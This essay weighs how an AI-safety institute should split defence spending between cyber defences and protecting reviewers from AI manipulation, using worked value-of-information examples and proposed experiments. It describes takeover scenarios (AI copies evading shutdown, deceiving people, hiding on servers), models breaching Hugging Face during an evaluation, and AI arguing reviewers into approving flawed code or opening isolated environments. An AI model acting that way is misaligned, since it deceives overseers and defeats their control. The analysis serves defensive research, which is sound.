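The result of a cyber test may be out of date within months. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to have completed it. By July, five other models had too, including one that anyone could download, according to Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026).

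Test results can differ between versions of a model with the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. The newest models were ahead of that trend.

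Tests of people who use AI to hack can become outdated just as quickly. An earlier study by the research organisation RAND found that AI assistance gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, concluded that the AI of April 2026 made cyberattacks possible for many more people than the models of 2025 had, including people without expertise. An institute that had relaxed its defences because of the RAND study would have been relying on an outdated result.

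Persuasion results have aged more slowly so far. In a single conversation, the models of 2026 moved opinion about as much as researchers had expected from experiments a year earlier. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found clear differences between seven models from the same period in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so a result for one developer's model is a poor guide to how persuasive another developer's model is.

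A persuasion test measures a particular model with particular people, and Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation exists only in the interaction between the two. A new model can make the result out of date, and so can a change in the people, though people probably change more slowly than models. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even brief teaching about AI helps people resist such persuasion, so a company that trains its reviewers would have to test them again.

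Researchers could separate the two causes by keeping one old model as a reference. If it persuades new participants less than it persuaded the original ones, people have become harder to persuade. If a new model persuades the same kind of people more than the old one does, the models have improved. The reference should be a model the researchers can store themselves, since companies withdraw old models from their services.

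### Four ways to compare the tests

The table sums up how the main kinds of test differ. The entries for overseers are partly guesses, for lack of a large study.

| Test | Noise | Distance from the danger | Ageing | Use for other decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion of the public | Low with 1,000 people per group | Large for overseers, moderate for voters | Slow so far | Limited by topic and country |
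| Persuasion of overseers | Moderate, since experts are scarce | Small if the work is realistic | Unknown | Wide among firms with similar reviews |
| Cyber | Low for "can it?", high for "how often?" | Moderate, since the simulated networks had no defenders | Months | Wide: release, security and repairs |
| Autonomy | High for the best models | Large for messy work | Months | Wide, including forecasts of AI progress |

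Autonomy tests become noisier as models approach the limits of the task set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's uncertainty range for one model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. ErnestScribbler found that a change in the analysis, accounting for failed human attempts, would also raise time horizons by 28% to 47%.

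Cyber tests are better than persuasion tests at showing whether a model can do something at all. The later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the earlier version in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference, but even one success shows that the model can carry out the attack. One person changing their mind after talking to a chatbot is much weaker evidence that the chatbot can persuade, because people change their minds for many reasons.

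A cyber result is also easier to reuse. It describes the model alone, so anyone deciding whether to release the model or which servers to protect can use it. A persuasion result from British policy debates may not hold for health advice or for people in India. Hackenburg and colleagues also keep most of their transcripts private, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models, so other researchers can do less with the data.

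### One more cyber test or a first study of overseers?

Each extra test of the same kind usually adds less. The table extends the earlier example of the two defence plans to as many as five tests, each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Number of tests | Value together | Added by the last test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.27 |
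| 3 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.11 |

The first test provides half the value of all five, and the others would add even less if they shared its errors.

Technical tests can also lose their value when models become too good at them. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, but AISI later found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. On a separate set of tasks, the best models did so well that AISI could estimate their time horizons only by limiting them to 2.5 million tokens. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described METR's expanded task set as nearly saturated within weeks of release, meaning the best models already succeeded on almost all of it. Running another leading model through a saturated test costs little, but the result is predictable.

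The cost of a first overseer study depends on how small a change it has to detect. Suppose reviewers normally approve 40% of flawed changes, and a company wants to know whether messages from an AI system raise this to 50%, the ten-point limit in the rule suggested earlier. For yes-or-no decisions, the sample-size formula becomes

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates. With 0.4 and 0.5, the company needs about 385 decisions per group. Decisions by the same reviewer tend to be alike, so it would be sensible to double this to 770. If each reviewer judges ten flawed changes, mixed in with sound ones, that is 77 reviewers per group and 154 altogether. At four hours each and $150 an hour, they would cost about $92,000. To detect a rise to 60%, the company would need only 38 reviewers, at about $23,000. These are estimates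 based on invented approval rates, and they leave out the staff who would write the flawed changes and analyse the results.

The larger study would cost about nine times as much as the $10,000 in computing for another run of an existing cyber test. Which one gives more value per dollar depends on how predictable the cyber result is. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the study has a 20% chance of changing the company's plan, and a change is worth the same whichever test leads to it. If the cyber test has a 1% chance of changing the plan, the study gives about twice as much value per dollar. If the cyber test's chance is 5%, as it might be for a much more capable new model on a test that is not yet saturated, the cyber test gives more than twice as much as the study.

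When the existing tests are saturated, the alternative is to build new ones, and the study looks much less expensive by comparison. At the same $150 an hour, paying its 154 reviewers would cost well under half as much as paying people to be timed on 20 new 27-hour tasks.

The study could still fail for lack of suitable volunteers. METR had this problem with an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. METR now considers the method unreliable. Busy reviewers who rely heavily on AI might likewise refuse to spend four hours on an experiment, and they may be the easiest to mislead. A company could reduce this problem by running the study during paid working hours and recording who declines.

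## When would knowing the answer leave the allocation unchanged?

A study of reviewers wastes money if the institute would divide its defence budget the same way whatever the result, even if the study has enough volunteers and measures their manipulability accurately. This can happen in seven ways, all of them open to dispute. The worked examples build on the earlier one with two defence plans, and all their numbers are invented.

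### The answer already seems clear

In that example, the institute put the probability of high manipulability at 0.3 and would change plans above about 0.45. A more confident institute might start at 0.05. A positive result from a test that is right 80% of the time would then raise the probability only to 0.17. The institute would keep the hard-power-heavy plan after either result, so EVSI is zero. A single test would have to be right more than 94% of the time to change this institute's plan.

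The test wouldn't change the plans of an institute that starts at 0.95 either, because a negative result lowers its probability only to 0.83, and it goes on training reviewers. The 80% test has value only for institutes that start between about 0.17 and 0.77.

A low probability of high manipulability doesn't justify skipping the test if the stakes are high enough. Suppose the reviewers guard something so dangerous that the manipulation-heavy plan is worth 100 units instead of 10 when manipulability is high. The switching point then falls from 0.45 to about 0.05, and the same test becomes worth 2.8 units to the institute that starts with a probability of 0.05.

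The institute may also be overconfident. The calculation uses the institute's own probability, so overconfidence will make tests seem to be worth little. If the director puts the probability at 0.05 and the head of security puts it at 0.4, the test is worth nothing by the director's estimate and 1.3 units by the head of security's. They should compare their evidence before they cancel the study. A quiet election is hardly evidence about reviewers, and the quiz takers did 15 points worse when an AI model argued for the wrong answer, which is a reason to doubt the director's estimate.

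### A compromise works well either way

The institute has had only two plans to choose from so far. Suppose it finds a mixed plan that trains the reviewers with the riskiest jobs and isolates the most important test environments.

| Plan | If manipulability is high (probability 0.3) | If manipulability is low (probability 0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation-heavy | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
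| Mixed | 8 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Hard-power-heavy | 4 | 7 | 6.1 |

The mixed plan is the best choice only when the institute doesn't know the truth. Having it as an option reduces EVPI from 1.8 to 1.3 units, because the institute now loses less by not knowing. The value of the 80% test falls proportionally more, from 0.74 to 0.32 units.

The mixed plan also changes which result matters. It is the best of the three plans when the probability of high manipulability is between 0.2 and 0.67. A positive result raises the probability to 0.63, so the institute stays with the mixed plan. A negative result lowers it to 0.10, and the institute moves its money to hard power. If the mixed plan were a little better, at 9 and 6.5 units, the institute would keep it after either result and the test would be worth nothing.

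Good compromises of this kind exist only if the first part of the money spent on a defence provides most of the benefit. If every pound were equally useful, an even split between the two original plans would yield 7 and 4.5 units, or 5.25 on average. That is worse than the hard-power-heavy plan, so the test would keep its full value. Training the ten reviewers with the most dangerous permissions probably helps more than training the next ten. But some defences are worth little until they are complete. For example, an isolated environment offers little protection if it has one unguarded connection to the internet.

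### One set of defences covers both routes

Suppose an institute had the resources to have an independent person check every consequential action, such as copying model weights or changing a security setting, and that this would stop most attacks of both kinds. The institute would then not need to find out which kind is more dangerous.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a general version of this for companies that test their AI products. A finding is worth nothing when the best repair is the same whatever the finding is, as when a company can repair everything at no cost. They also show how findings become valuable when repairs are costly or the company can't make them all. In their example, a product has two possible faults, exactly one of which is real and would cost the company 10 units, and each repair costs 1 unit.

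| Repairs the company can make | Expected gain without a test | Gain if it knows the real fault | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |

If a rich institute can protect both routes, a test saves it only the cost of protecting the one that didn't need it. An institute with few staff gains much more from knowing where to put them.

Independent checks also cover the two routes unequally, because an attacker who changes files directly may never need anyone's approval. A second person adds little if the same explanation misleads both people, so a study of manipulability could still change how the institute sets up the checks.

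### Hard power is enough by itself

If AI systems can do all their damage by technical means, protecting reviewers from manipulation will not prevent it. Holden Karnofsky made an argument of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and he explicitly set subtle manipulation aside.

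Other writers had worried about an AI system far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky argued that systems with roughly human abilities would be dangerous too, because there could be so many of them. He imagined a company training an AI system that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He estimated that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal in number to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and develop weapons. He thought that if they worked together against humanity, they could probably find somewhere to run where nobody could switch them off.

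Technical attacks by AI systems are no longer hypothetical. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

How much this matters for the defence budget depends on whether an attacker can use either route or needs both. Suppose the technical route succeeds 90% of the time, and training reviewers cuts the success rate of the manipulation route from 50% to 10%. If the two routes succeed or fail independently, the chance of harm is as follows.

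| Kind of attack | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 95% | 91% | 4 points |
| The attack needs both parts | 45% | 9% | 36 points |

If an AI has strong technical ability, training reviewers to resist manipulation is almost useless when an attack can succeed through either technical ability or manipulation, but very valuable when it needs both, because the reviewers are then the only thing likely to stop it.

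Karnofsky's own scenario is partly an attack of the second kind. In the appendix to the Cold Takes essay, the AI systems need property and servers that are safe from shutdown, and one way to get them is to recruit people through manipulation, deception, threats or genuine promises. But he also describes ways that involve less persuasion, such as the systems using security holes to hide their activity on a company's servers. Systems with a lot of money could also pay people, including people who are hard to manipulate.

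He also assumes that the AI systems cooperate. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reply to the essay, objects that they would have to coordinate fluidly across a huge population. If they can't, a smaller number of systems may depend more on human help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a system can be dangerous without excelling at everything, because several moderate abilities can be effective together. A model that is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at deceiving people could pass a separate safety test for each and still carry out an attack that uses both.

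Ordinary cyberattacks often begin with deception. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from 2025. Attackers first got in through software flaws in 31% of cases, phishing (deceptive messages) in 16%, and pretexting (winning someone's trust with an invented story) in 6%. Verizon also found a "human element" in 62% of breaches, but that category is much wider than deception.

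Reuters (2026) reported a UK government survey in which phishing was the most common kind of attack, experienced by 38% of businesses in the past year. That figure includes failed attempts, so it is weaker evidence of how often deception works than Verizon's figures are. In Verizon's data, roughly a fifth of breaches begin with deception, which is too many for an institute to treat the routes as separate. But more breaches begin with software flaws, so many attackers evidently don't deceive anyone. An institute that defends against both kinds of attacker can't assume that reviewer training is useless, or that it is the last line of defence.

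### Attackers go where the defence is weaker

An institute can act on an accurate study and be no safer for it. Suppose an attacker can succeed 40% of the time by manipulating staff or 30% of the time by technical means, and always uses the better method. The institute learns the first figure from a study and moves money from technical defence to staff training. Manipulation now succeeds 30% of the time and technical attacks 40%, so the attacker switches methods and succeeds as often as before.

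The result is different if the defences start far out of balance. If manipulation succeeds 60% of the time and technical attack 10%, the institute can move twice as much money and bring the rates to 40% and 30%, which lowers the attacker's best chance from 60% to 40%. Attackers who adapt therefore make fine adjustments less valuable, but they make it more important to find a route the institute has badly neglected, which requires measuring both routes.

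The Verizon figures show that attackers' methods shift. Stolen or guessed login details had been the most common way in, but they fell to 13% of breaches while software flaws rose to 31%. Over the same period, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the most critical flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median repair time rose from 32 to 43 days.

These figures are consistent with attackers moving to the weaker defence, but they don't establish it. The typical organisation also had about 50% more critical flaws to repair, so attackers may just have had more opportunities. Phishing was at 16% in both years. Criminals also specialise, and a gang that is good at telephone fraud can't immediately start writing attack software. An AI system with both abilities might switch much faster, so past crime figures are a doubtful guide.

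### The result comes too late, or nobody can act on it

If a study has only a 50% chance of finishing before the institute has to set its budget, the value of the 80% test in the original example falls from 0.74 to 0.37 units. If nobody has the authority or the staff to change the budget, the test's value falls to zero.

Zhang and Esposito's data come from micro1, a company whose tests had some of these problems. It uses an AI agent called Zara to interview job candidates by video. From March to August 2026, its reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one batch every two weeks. In those five months, the company changed the live version's behaviour only three times, once in April and twice in July.

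The share of interviews with critical failures rose from 2.8% in late March to a peak of 6.3% in early May. The next recorded change to the live version came more than two months later, by which time the failure rate had begun to fall. Zhang and Esposito think the company probably lacked the capacity to make repairs more than it lacked information. But they point out that a company that saves up changes to release together would leave the same record.

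Some of the findings were probably out of date by the time the company could use them. Zhang and Esposito estimate how long an evaluation stays informative from

$$s = \frac{D^2 - P}{q}$$

where *s* is the number of weeks, *D* is the smallest change in quality the company cares about, *P* is the uncertainty that remains just after an evaluation, and *q* is how much uncertainty each further week adds (both *P* and *q* are variances). For changes as large as the one in April, the answer was about five weeks, though the data allow anything from one to 21. The gap between the April and July changes was nearly 14 weeks.

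The tests may still have prevented some harm. Reviewers also scored a pre-release version, and their average rating of it fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10. The faulty version never reached candidates, but the records don't show whether engineers fixed it because of the ratings or had noticed the problem themselves. No entry in the change log mentions an evaluation finding.

This example covers one company with an ordinary commercial product, so it can't show how often safety tests go unused. OpenAI acted on the Astra results within days, under a threshold it had set in advance. Decisions about reviewers can also be slower. An institute that sets its training budget once a year can use a six-month study if the study starts early enough and people's responses don't change much in the meantime.

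### Later systems may do what today's cannot

A persuasion test can show that a model manipulated some people, but it can't rule out that a later model will, or even that the same model could do better with different instructions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore describes test results as lower bounds on ability. In its cybersecurity example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

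A lower bound makes an alarming result more useful than a reassuring one for any plan that has to last. Suppose the institute's plan must cover the next two years of models. The institute thinks there is a 0.125 chance that today's model can manipulate reviewers, and assumes that if it can, later models can too. If today's model can't, the institute gives later ones a 0.2 chance. The overall chance that later models can manipulate reviewers is then 0.3, the probability in the original example.

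Now suppose a test could establish with certainty what today's model can do. An alarming result would raise the probability from 0.3 to 1, and the institute would switch plans and gain 6 units. A reassuring result would lower it only to 0.2, and the institute would keep its plan, so only an alarming result adds value. The chance of an alarming result is 0.125, so the test is worth 0.125 × 6 = 0.75 units.

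Even a perfect test of today's model may not change how an already worried institute allocates its money. Suppose the institute thinks today's model has a 0.2 chance of being able to manipulate people easily, and that later models have a 0.5 chance if today's can't. The probability that either today's model or later ones can is then 0.6, so the institute starts with the manipulation-heavy plan. An alarming result would support that plan. A reassuring one would lower the probability to 0.5, which is still above the switching point, so the institute couldn't justify moving money away from its reviewers.

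Alarming results also tell more when the danger is a rare event. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a run of tests without a failure should change someone's mind. If the failure rate is *p*₁ for a dangerous model and *p*₀ for an acceptable one, then *n* independent tests without a failure multiply the odds of danger by

$$\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

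The table applies this to an institute that starts at 0.3 and runs 520 tests, the size of one public benchmark. A failure here means the AI system gets a reviewer to make a disastrous mistake. A dangerous model does this twice as often as an acceptable one.

| Failure rate of a dangerous model | Probability of danger after no failures | Probability of danger after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
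| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

If a dangerous model fails once in 10,000 attempts, 520 tests without a failure are almost no evidence of safety. A single failure is much stronger evidence of danger, though only just enough to move the institute past its switching point of about 0.45.

When failures are common, a reassuring result is stronger evidence than an alarming one. A model that fails once in 100 attempts should fail about five times in 520, so a run with no failures is very good evidence that the model is not that dangerous. Even one failure is reassuring, because a dangerous model would be expected to fail more often. Kaur therefore rejects the view that clean results are close to worthless. This reasoning applies to whether reviewers approve flawed code, since the programmers who judged AI-written checks accepted about half of the bad ones, but not to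 whether one engineer in thousands would hand over a model's weights.

A better test can also make a reassuring result more useful. In Kaur's example, a skilled team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries once and doesn't succeed, an institute that started with a 0.3 probability that the model is dangerous should lower it to about 0.05. An ordinary benchmark would need roughly 4,400 tests to provide as much evidence when dangerous models fail once in 1,000 attempts.

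A reassuring result can still go out of date. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin. An institute that did this could spend a little less on reviewers without relying on the test completely. It could also make the change for one generation of models and test again with the next. An alarming result can go out of date too, because people may become warier or developers may train later models not to manipulate. But the institute would then spend too much on reviewers for a while, which is easier to correct than a theft of model weights.

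### Questions to ask before paying for a study

An institute can check for most of these problems in a meeting, before it recruits anyone. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend identifying the decision that depends on a test before designing the test. They also want experts to agree during the design on what counts as a dangerous result, because disagreement does more damage once the results are in. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting tests that includes which outcomes would trigger which actions.

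*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests a useful exercise for the people who make such decisions. They list the claims that seem most important and mark the ones they could remove without changing the decision. If "our reviewers are hard to manipulate" is one of those, the study is unnecessary. For a persuasion study, the planner could ask:

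- What would we do after the most alarming result we can imagine, and after the most reassuring? If the answer is the same, what would have to change for it to differ?
- How likely do we think it is that reviewers are easy to manipulate, and does our evidence come from people like them?
- Is there a compromise, or a set of checks against both kinds of attack, that we would pay for anyway?
- Would an attacker who couldn't manipulate our staff succeed by technical means, or does the attack need both?
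- If we strengthen one defence, how quickly could attackers switch to the other?
- Who can move the money, by what date must they decide, and what would it cost to wait for the result?
- For how many new models would we go on trusting a reassuring result?

The institute can sometimes fix a study that would otherwise leave the allocation unchanged. If nobody is responsible for acting on the result, the institute can first appoint someone and agree on a rule. If the study would finish too late, a smaller one might finish in time. But if a compromise plan would be best after any likely result, the institute should adopt it now and spend the study's budget on something else.

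## Which experiments would most change the balance?

In most persuasion experiments so far, volunteers have given their opinions just after a conversation. Six other kinds of study could do more to change how an institute divides its defence budget. The table shows what result each would need to change that division. The thresholds are invented, and an institute should set its own before it sees any results.

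| Study | Would favour manipulation defences | Would favour technical defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers checking work with planted flaws | An AI's arguments raise approvals of flawed work by over ten points | The rise is under three points |
| Months with a trusted assistant | Long-term users follow its rare bad advice more often than new users do | Long-term users follow it no more often |
| Models trained to persuade | Effects on people keep growing with training | Effects level off near today's |
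| Requests that cost the person something | Some engineers break a rule even when it costs them $200 | Hardly anyone does once the cost passes a few dollars |
| Voice and video | A voice or face makes the same argument much stronger | Text works as well |
| Trials of defences | A cheap defence removes most of the effect | No affordable defence helps |

### Why another opinion survey would change little

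Another survey experiment on the public would be cheap and probably accurate, but it would be unlikely to change an institute's decisions. The seven-model comparison by Chen and colleagues already showed leading models outperforming standard campaign advertisements, and an institute that expects a shift of 9 to 14 points would act the same way whether the result was 11 or 13.

We know much less about how much of such an effect would remain outside a survey. In their earlier work on chatbot campaigns, Chen and colleagues told 12 academics and campaign practitioners about a video that had shifted opinion by 16 points in a survey. They asked them to guess how much of that shift would remain a day after people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement. The examples in the question ranged from all 16 points down to 0.16. Misjudging the survey effect by two points changes the final estimate by an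 eighth, but misjudging the share that remains could change it by a factor of up to 100.

### Reviewers checking work with planted flaws

Researchers could plant known flaws in real software changes and randomly assign professional reviewers to two groups. One group would see only the changes, while the other would also exchange messages with an AI system that argues for approval. Comparing the groups' mistakes would show how much the AI system's arguments add to the reviewers' ordinary mistakes.

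Both groups should earn a bonus for correct decisions, to rule out the objection that participants had no reason to try. The bonus probably won't improve their accuracy much. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters working without AI help were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Together, the reviewers caught all but seven errors, and Litvak had created all seven by deleting information. A study of code reviewers should therefore include missing safety checks as well as faulty lines.

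The two groups also need the same opportunity to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that caught a third of planted errors in financial drafts when it could look up one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine. That result isn't about people, but if reading the AI's messages left human reviewers less time to check, researchers could mistake the effect of haste for persuasion. Researchers should also score reviewers' decisions rather than rely on their confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

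The main danger is that the study overstates how well reviewers catch flaws. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and a study with many planted flaws keeps people alert. The $92,000 design described earlier gave each of 154 reviewers ten flawed changes in four hours. If half of all the changes are flawed, reviewers have 12 minutes for each change. If only one in ten is flawed, seeing ten flaws at the same pace takes 20 hours, and the cost rises to about $460,000. It would be cheaper to give most reviewers the four-hour version and a small group the more realistic 20-hour version, to see how much detection falls.

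The ethical limits are mild. Researchers should keep the flawed code out of real products and keep individual scores from employers, since a reviewer who did badly could lose their job.

### Months with an assistant people already trust

The reviewers in that study would deal with an AI system for an afternoon. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens over five conversations. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an AI adviser, and could then change their answers. Some had an adviser that was always right, and others had one that was always wrong.

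When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them no more often, at 38%. An engineer who approves a hidden flaw may not get feedback for months, or may never get it.

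Five short conversations can't show what happens after half a year of daily use. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that over successive sessions, people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves. Effects may not always fade between sessions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in people's moral judgements grew stronger over at least two weeks.

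A longer study could give professionals an assistant that is honest for six months, then have it argue for the wrong answer on a few tasks. A comparison group would use the same assistant for the first time on those tasks. Half of each group would find out quickly whether their decisions were right.

*Talk2AI* (2026) shows that a study of several weeks is practical, since 770 Italians completed four weekly conversations. Paying 200 professionals $150 an hour for half an hour a week over six months would cost about $390,000. The assistant's developer might replace the model during the study.

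Dropout is the main thing that could make this study misleading. People who stop trusting the assistant may also stop taking part, which would make trust seem to grow among those who remain. In *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), only 287 of 576 participants returned after about two months. Researchers would have to pay participants to answer the final questions even if they had stopped using the assistant.

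### Models trained to persuade

Most models in earlier experiments were told to persuade but not specially trained to do it. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to pick among draft replies. An attacker could go further and train the model that writes the replies, rewarding it whenever a listener's belief changes.

Researchers have done this with simulated listeners. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model improved but remained weaker than leading models. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), training more than doubled one model's effect on a stubborn simulated listener. In one set of tests, made-up claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. It is unknown how much of this would work on people.

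To find out whether effects on people level off, researchers could save six versions of a model at different stages of training and test each on the public. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 28 points, as in the earlier invented example, and people's first answers predict their later ones well. Detecting a difference of two points between versions would then take about 1,100 people per version. Paying participants would cost about £27,000, excluding the cost of training the model and keeping it secure.

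A levelling-off in measured persuasion could be falsely reassuring. The training method might have reached its limit while a better one would keep improving, or participants might already be so near the top of the scale that it can't record further change. Starting with people who strongly disagree would help with the scale problem.

This study also carries a risk that the others mostly don't, because it would create the dangerous tool it is meant to measure. The researchers would have to guard the model's weights, keep the transcripts private, and choose topics on which a false claim would do little harm before they corrected it. They could still publish how the effect changed with training.

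### Requests that cost the person something

An institute worried that an AI could persuade an engineer to open an isolated environment needs evidence on whether AI can persuade people to act against their duties or interests. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

Researchers can raise the stakes in a simulation that participants have agreed to. Engineers could work for two hours in a copy of a company's systems, under a rule never to give an AI agent internet access. Each would have a deposit of $2, $20 or $200, chosen at random, and would lose it by breaking the rule. The agent would ask some engineers for access only once and would argue with the others. The difference in how often the two groups broke the rule would measure the effect of persuasion rather than carelessness, and comparing the three deposits would show how quickly compliance with the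 agent's request falls as engineers have more money to lose.

With 300 engineers at $150 an hour, pay would come to $90,000. Deposits would add about $22,000 if everyone kept theirs.

Because participants know that no real network is at risk, some may break the rule out of curiosity. Others may follow it more carefully than usual because researchers are watching. The comparison between groups is therefore more trustworthy than the share who break the rule in any one group.

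Even if none of the 300 engineers broke the rule, the true rate could be as high as 1%, which is too high for a company where 100 engineers can open the environment.

### Voice and video

Almost all the large experiments used text, but AI systems can also talk, and some appear on screen with a face. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn compared four talking characters, including a beluga whale and a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, with a text chatbot and with no conversation at all. Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to any of the four characters chose more sustainable products than people who had used the chatbot. The chatbot users chose about the same as people who had no conversation. But nobody bought anything, and the experiment can't separate the effects of voice and face.

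In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people in the United Kingdom discuss feminism aloud with GPT-4o or, in a control group, record their own views. The model shifted opinion in whichever direction researchers had told it to lean, but the study had no text version for comparison. Moore and colleagues included both text and audio, but had only 24 people in the audio group.

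Either result is plausible. A voice may create trust, but speech is slow, and AI's advantage in text seems to come from the number of claims it can make. The spoken conversations about feminism averaged about 1,300 words in ten minutes. In the text experiments on expert persuaders, the AI alone wrote nearly 1,800 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text.

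A good study would compare text, voice, and voice with a face, using the same model and the same arguments. A study of about 2,800 members of the public could detect a difference of 0.13 standard deviations and would cost about £11,000. If the spoken replies were shorter than the written ones, voice could seem less persuasive than it is. Researchers also need to tell participants when a familiar face is an imitation, as Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn did.

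Even a large effect would change little for code reviewers, who mostly read. It would matter more for bank and help desk staff, because an AI system could imitate a colleague on the phone.

### Testing the defences themselves

A warning is the easiest defence to test. Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, published in September 2026 in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Some participants first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. A language model then argued, usually against the participant's view, about housing policy in the first experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the second.

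The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would take made no detectable further difference. People's general trust in AI hardly changed.

In absolute terms, the reduction averaged only about two points on a 100-point scale, presumably because the conversations in the larger experiment didn't move people very far even without a warning. Orchinik and Rand also measured people's views straight after the conversation. A reviewer who saw the same warning every morning might soon stop reading it.

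Other trials had mixed results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr found that a label reading "AI-generated content" did not reduce persuasion, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Showing people the chatbot's instructions cut its persuasive effect from about 13 points to 6.3, but an attacker would not supply those instructions.

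In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a fifth of the catalogue. When they weren't told about the promotion, 61.2% chose a promoted book. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% did, and the difference could be due to chance.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied conversations in which an AI talks people out of conspiracy theories. Forbidding the AI to use evidence and reasoning weakened the effect. Neither telling participants about the AI's aim nor halving the length of its replies detectably weakened it, but each of those groups had fewer than 140 people, so a reduction of less than half could have gone undetected.

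Warnings may therefore have less effect when the AI has good evidence, which is how reviewers should respond. But a warning could also make people reject everything, so a trial with reviewers has to count the sound changes they reject as well as the flawed ones they approve.

The planted-flaw study already provides most of what such a trial needs. A second approver who never sees the AI's messages is in the same position as the reviewers in the first group. Researchers can pair decisions from the two groups to estimate how many flaws would get past both approvers, without recruiting anyone else.

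Testing a warning and a limit on message length would take two more groups of 77 reviewers and cost about $92,000. Groups of that size are large enough to detect a defence that halves a 20-point rise. If the AI's arguments add only ten points, detecting a defence that halves the rise would take about 310 reviewers per group. So it makes sense to run the planted-flaw study first and add the defences only if the rise is large.

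A defence trial could mislead mainly by testing a weak attack. When Salvi and colleagues told one chatbot to hide its intentions, people identified the promoted books less than 10% of the time. Researchers should let the AI system adapt to each defence, because a real attacker would adapt too.

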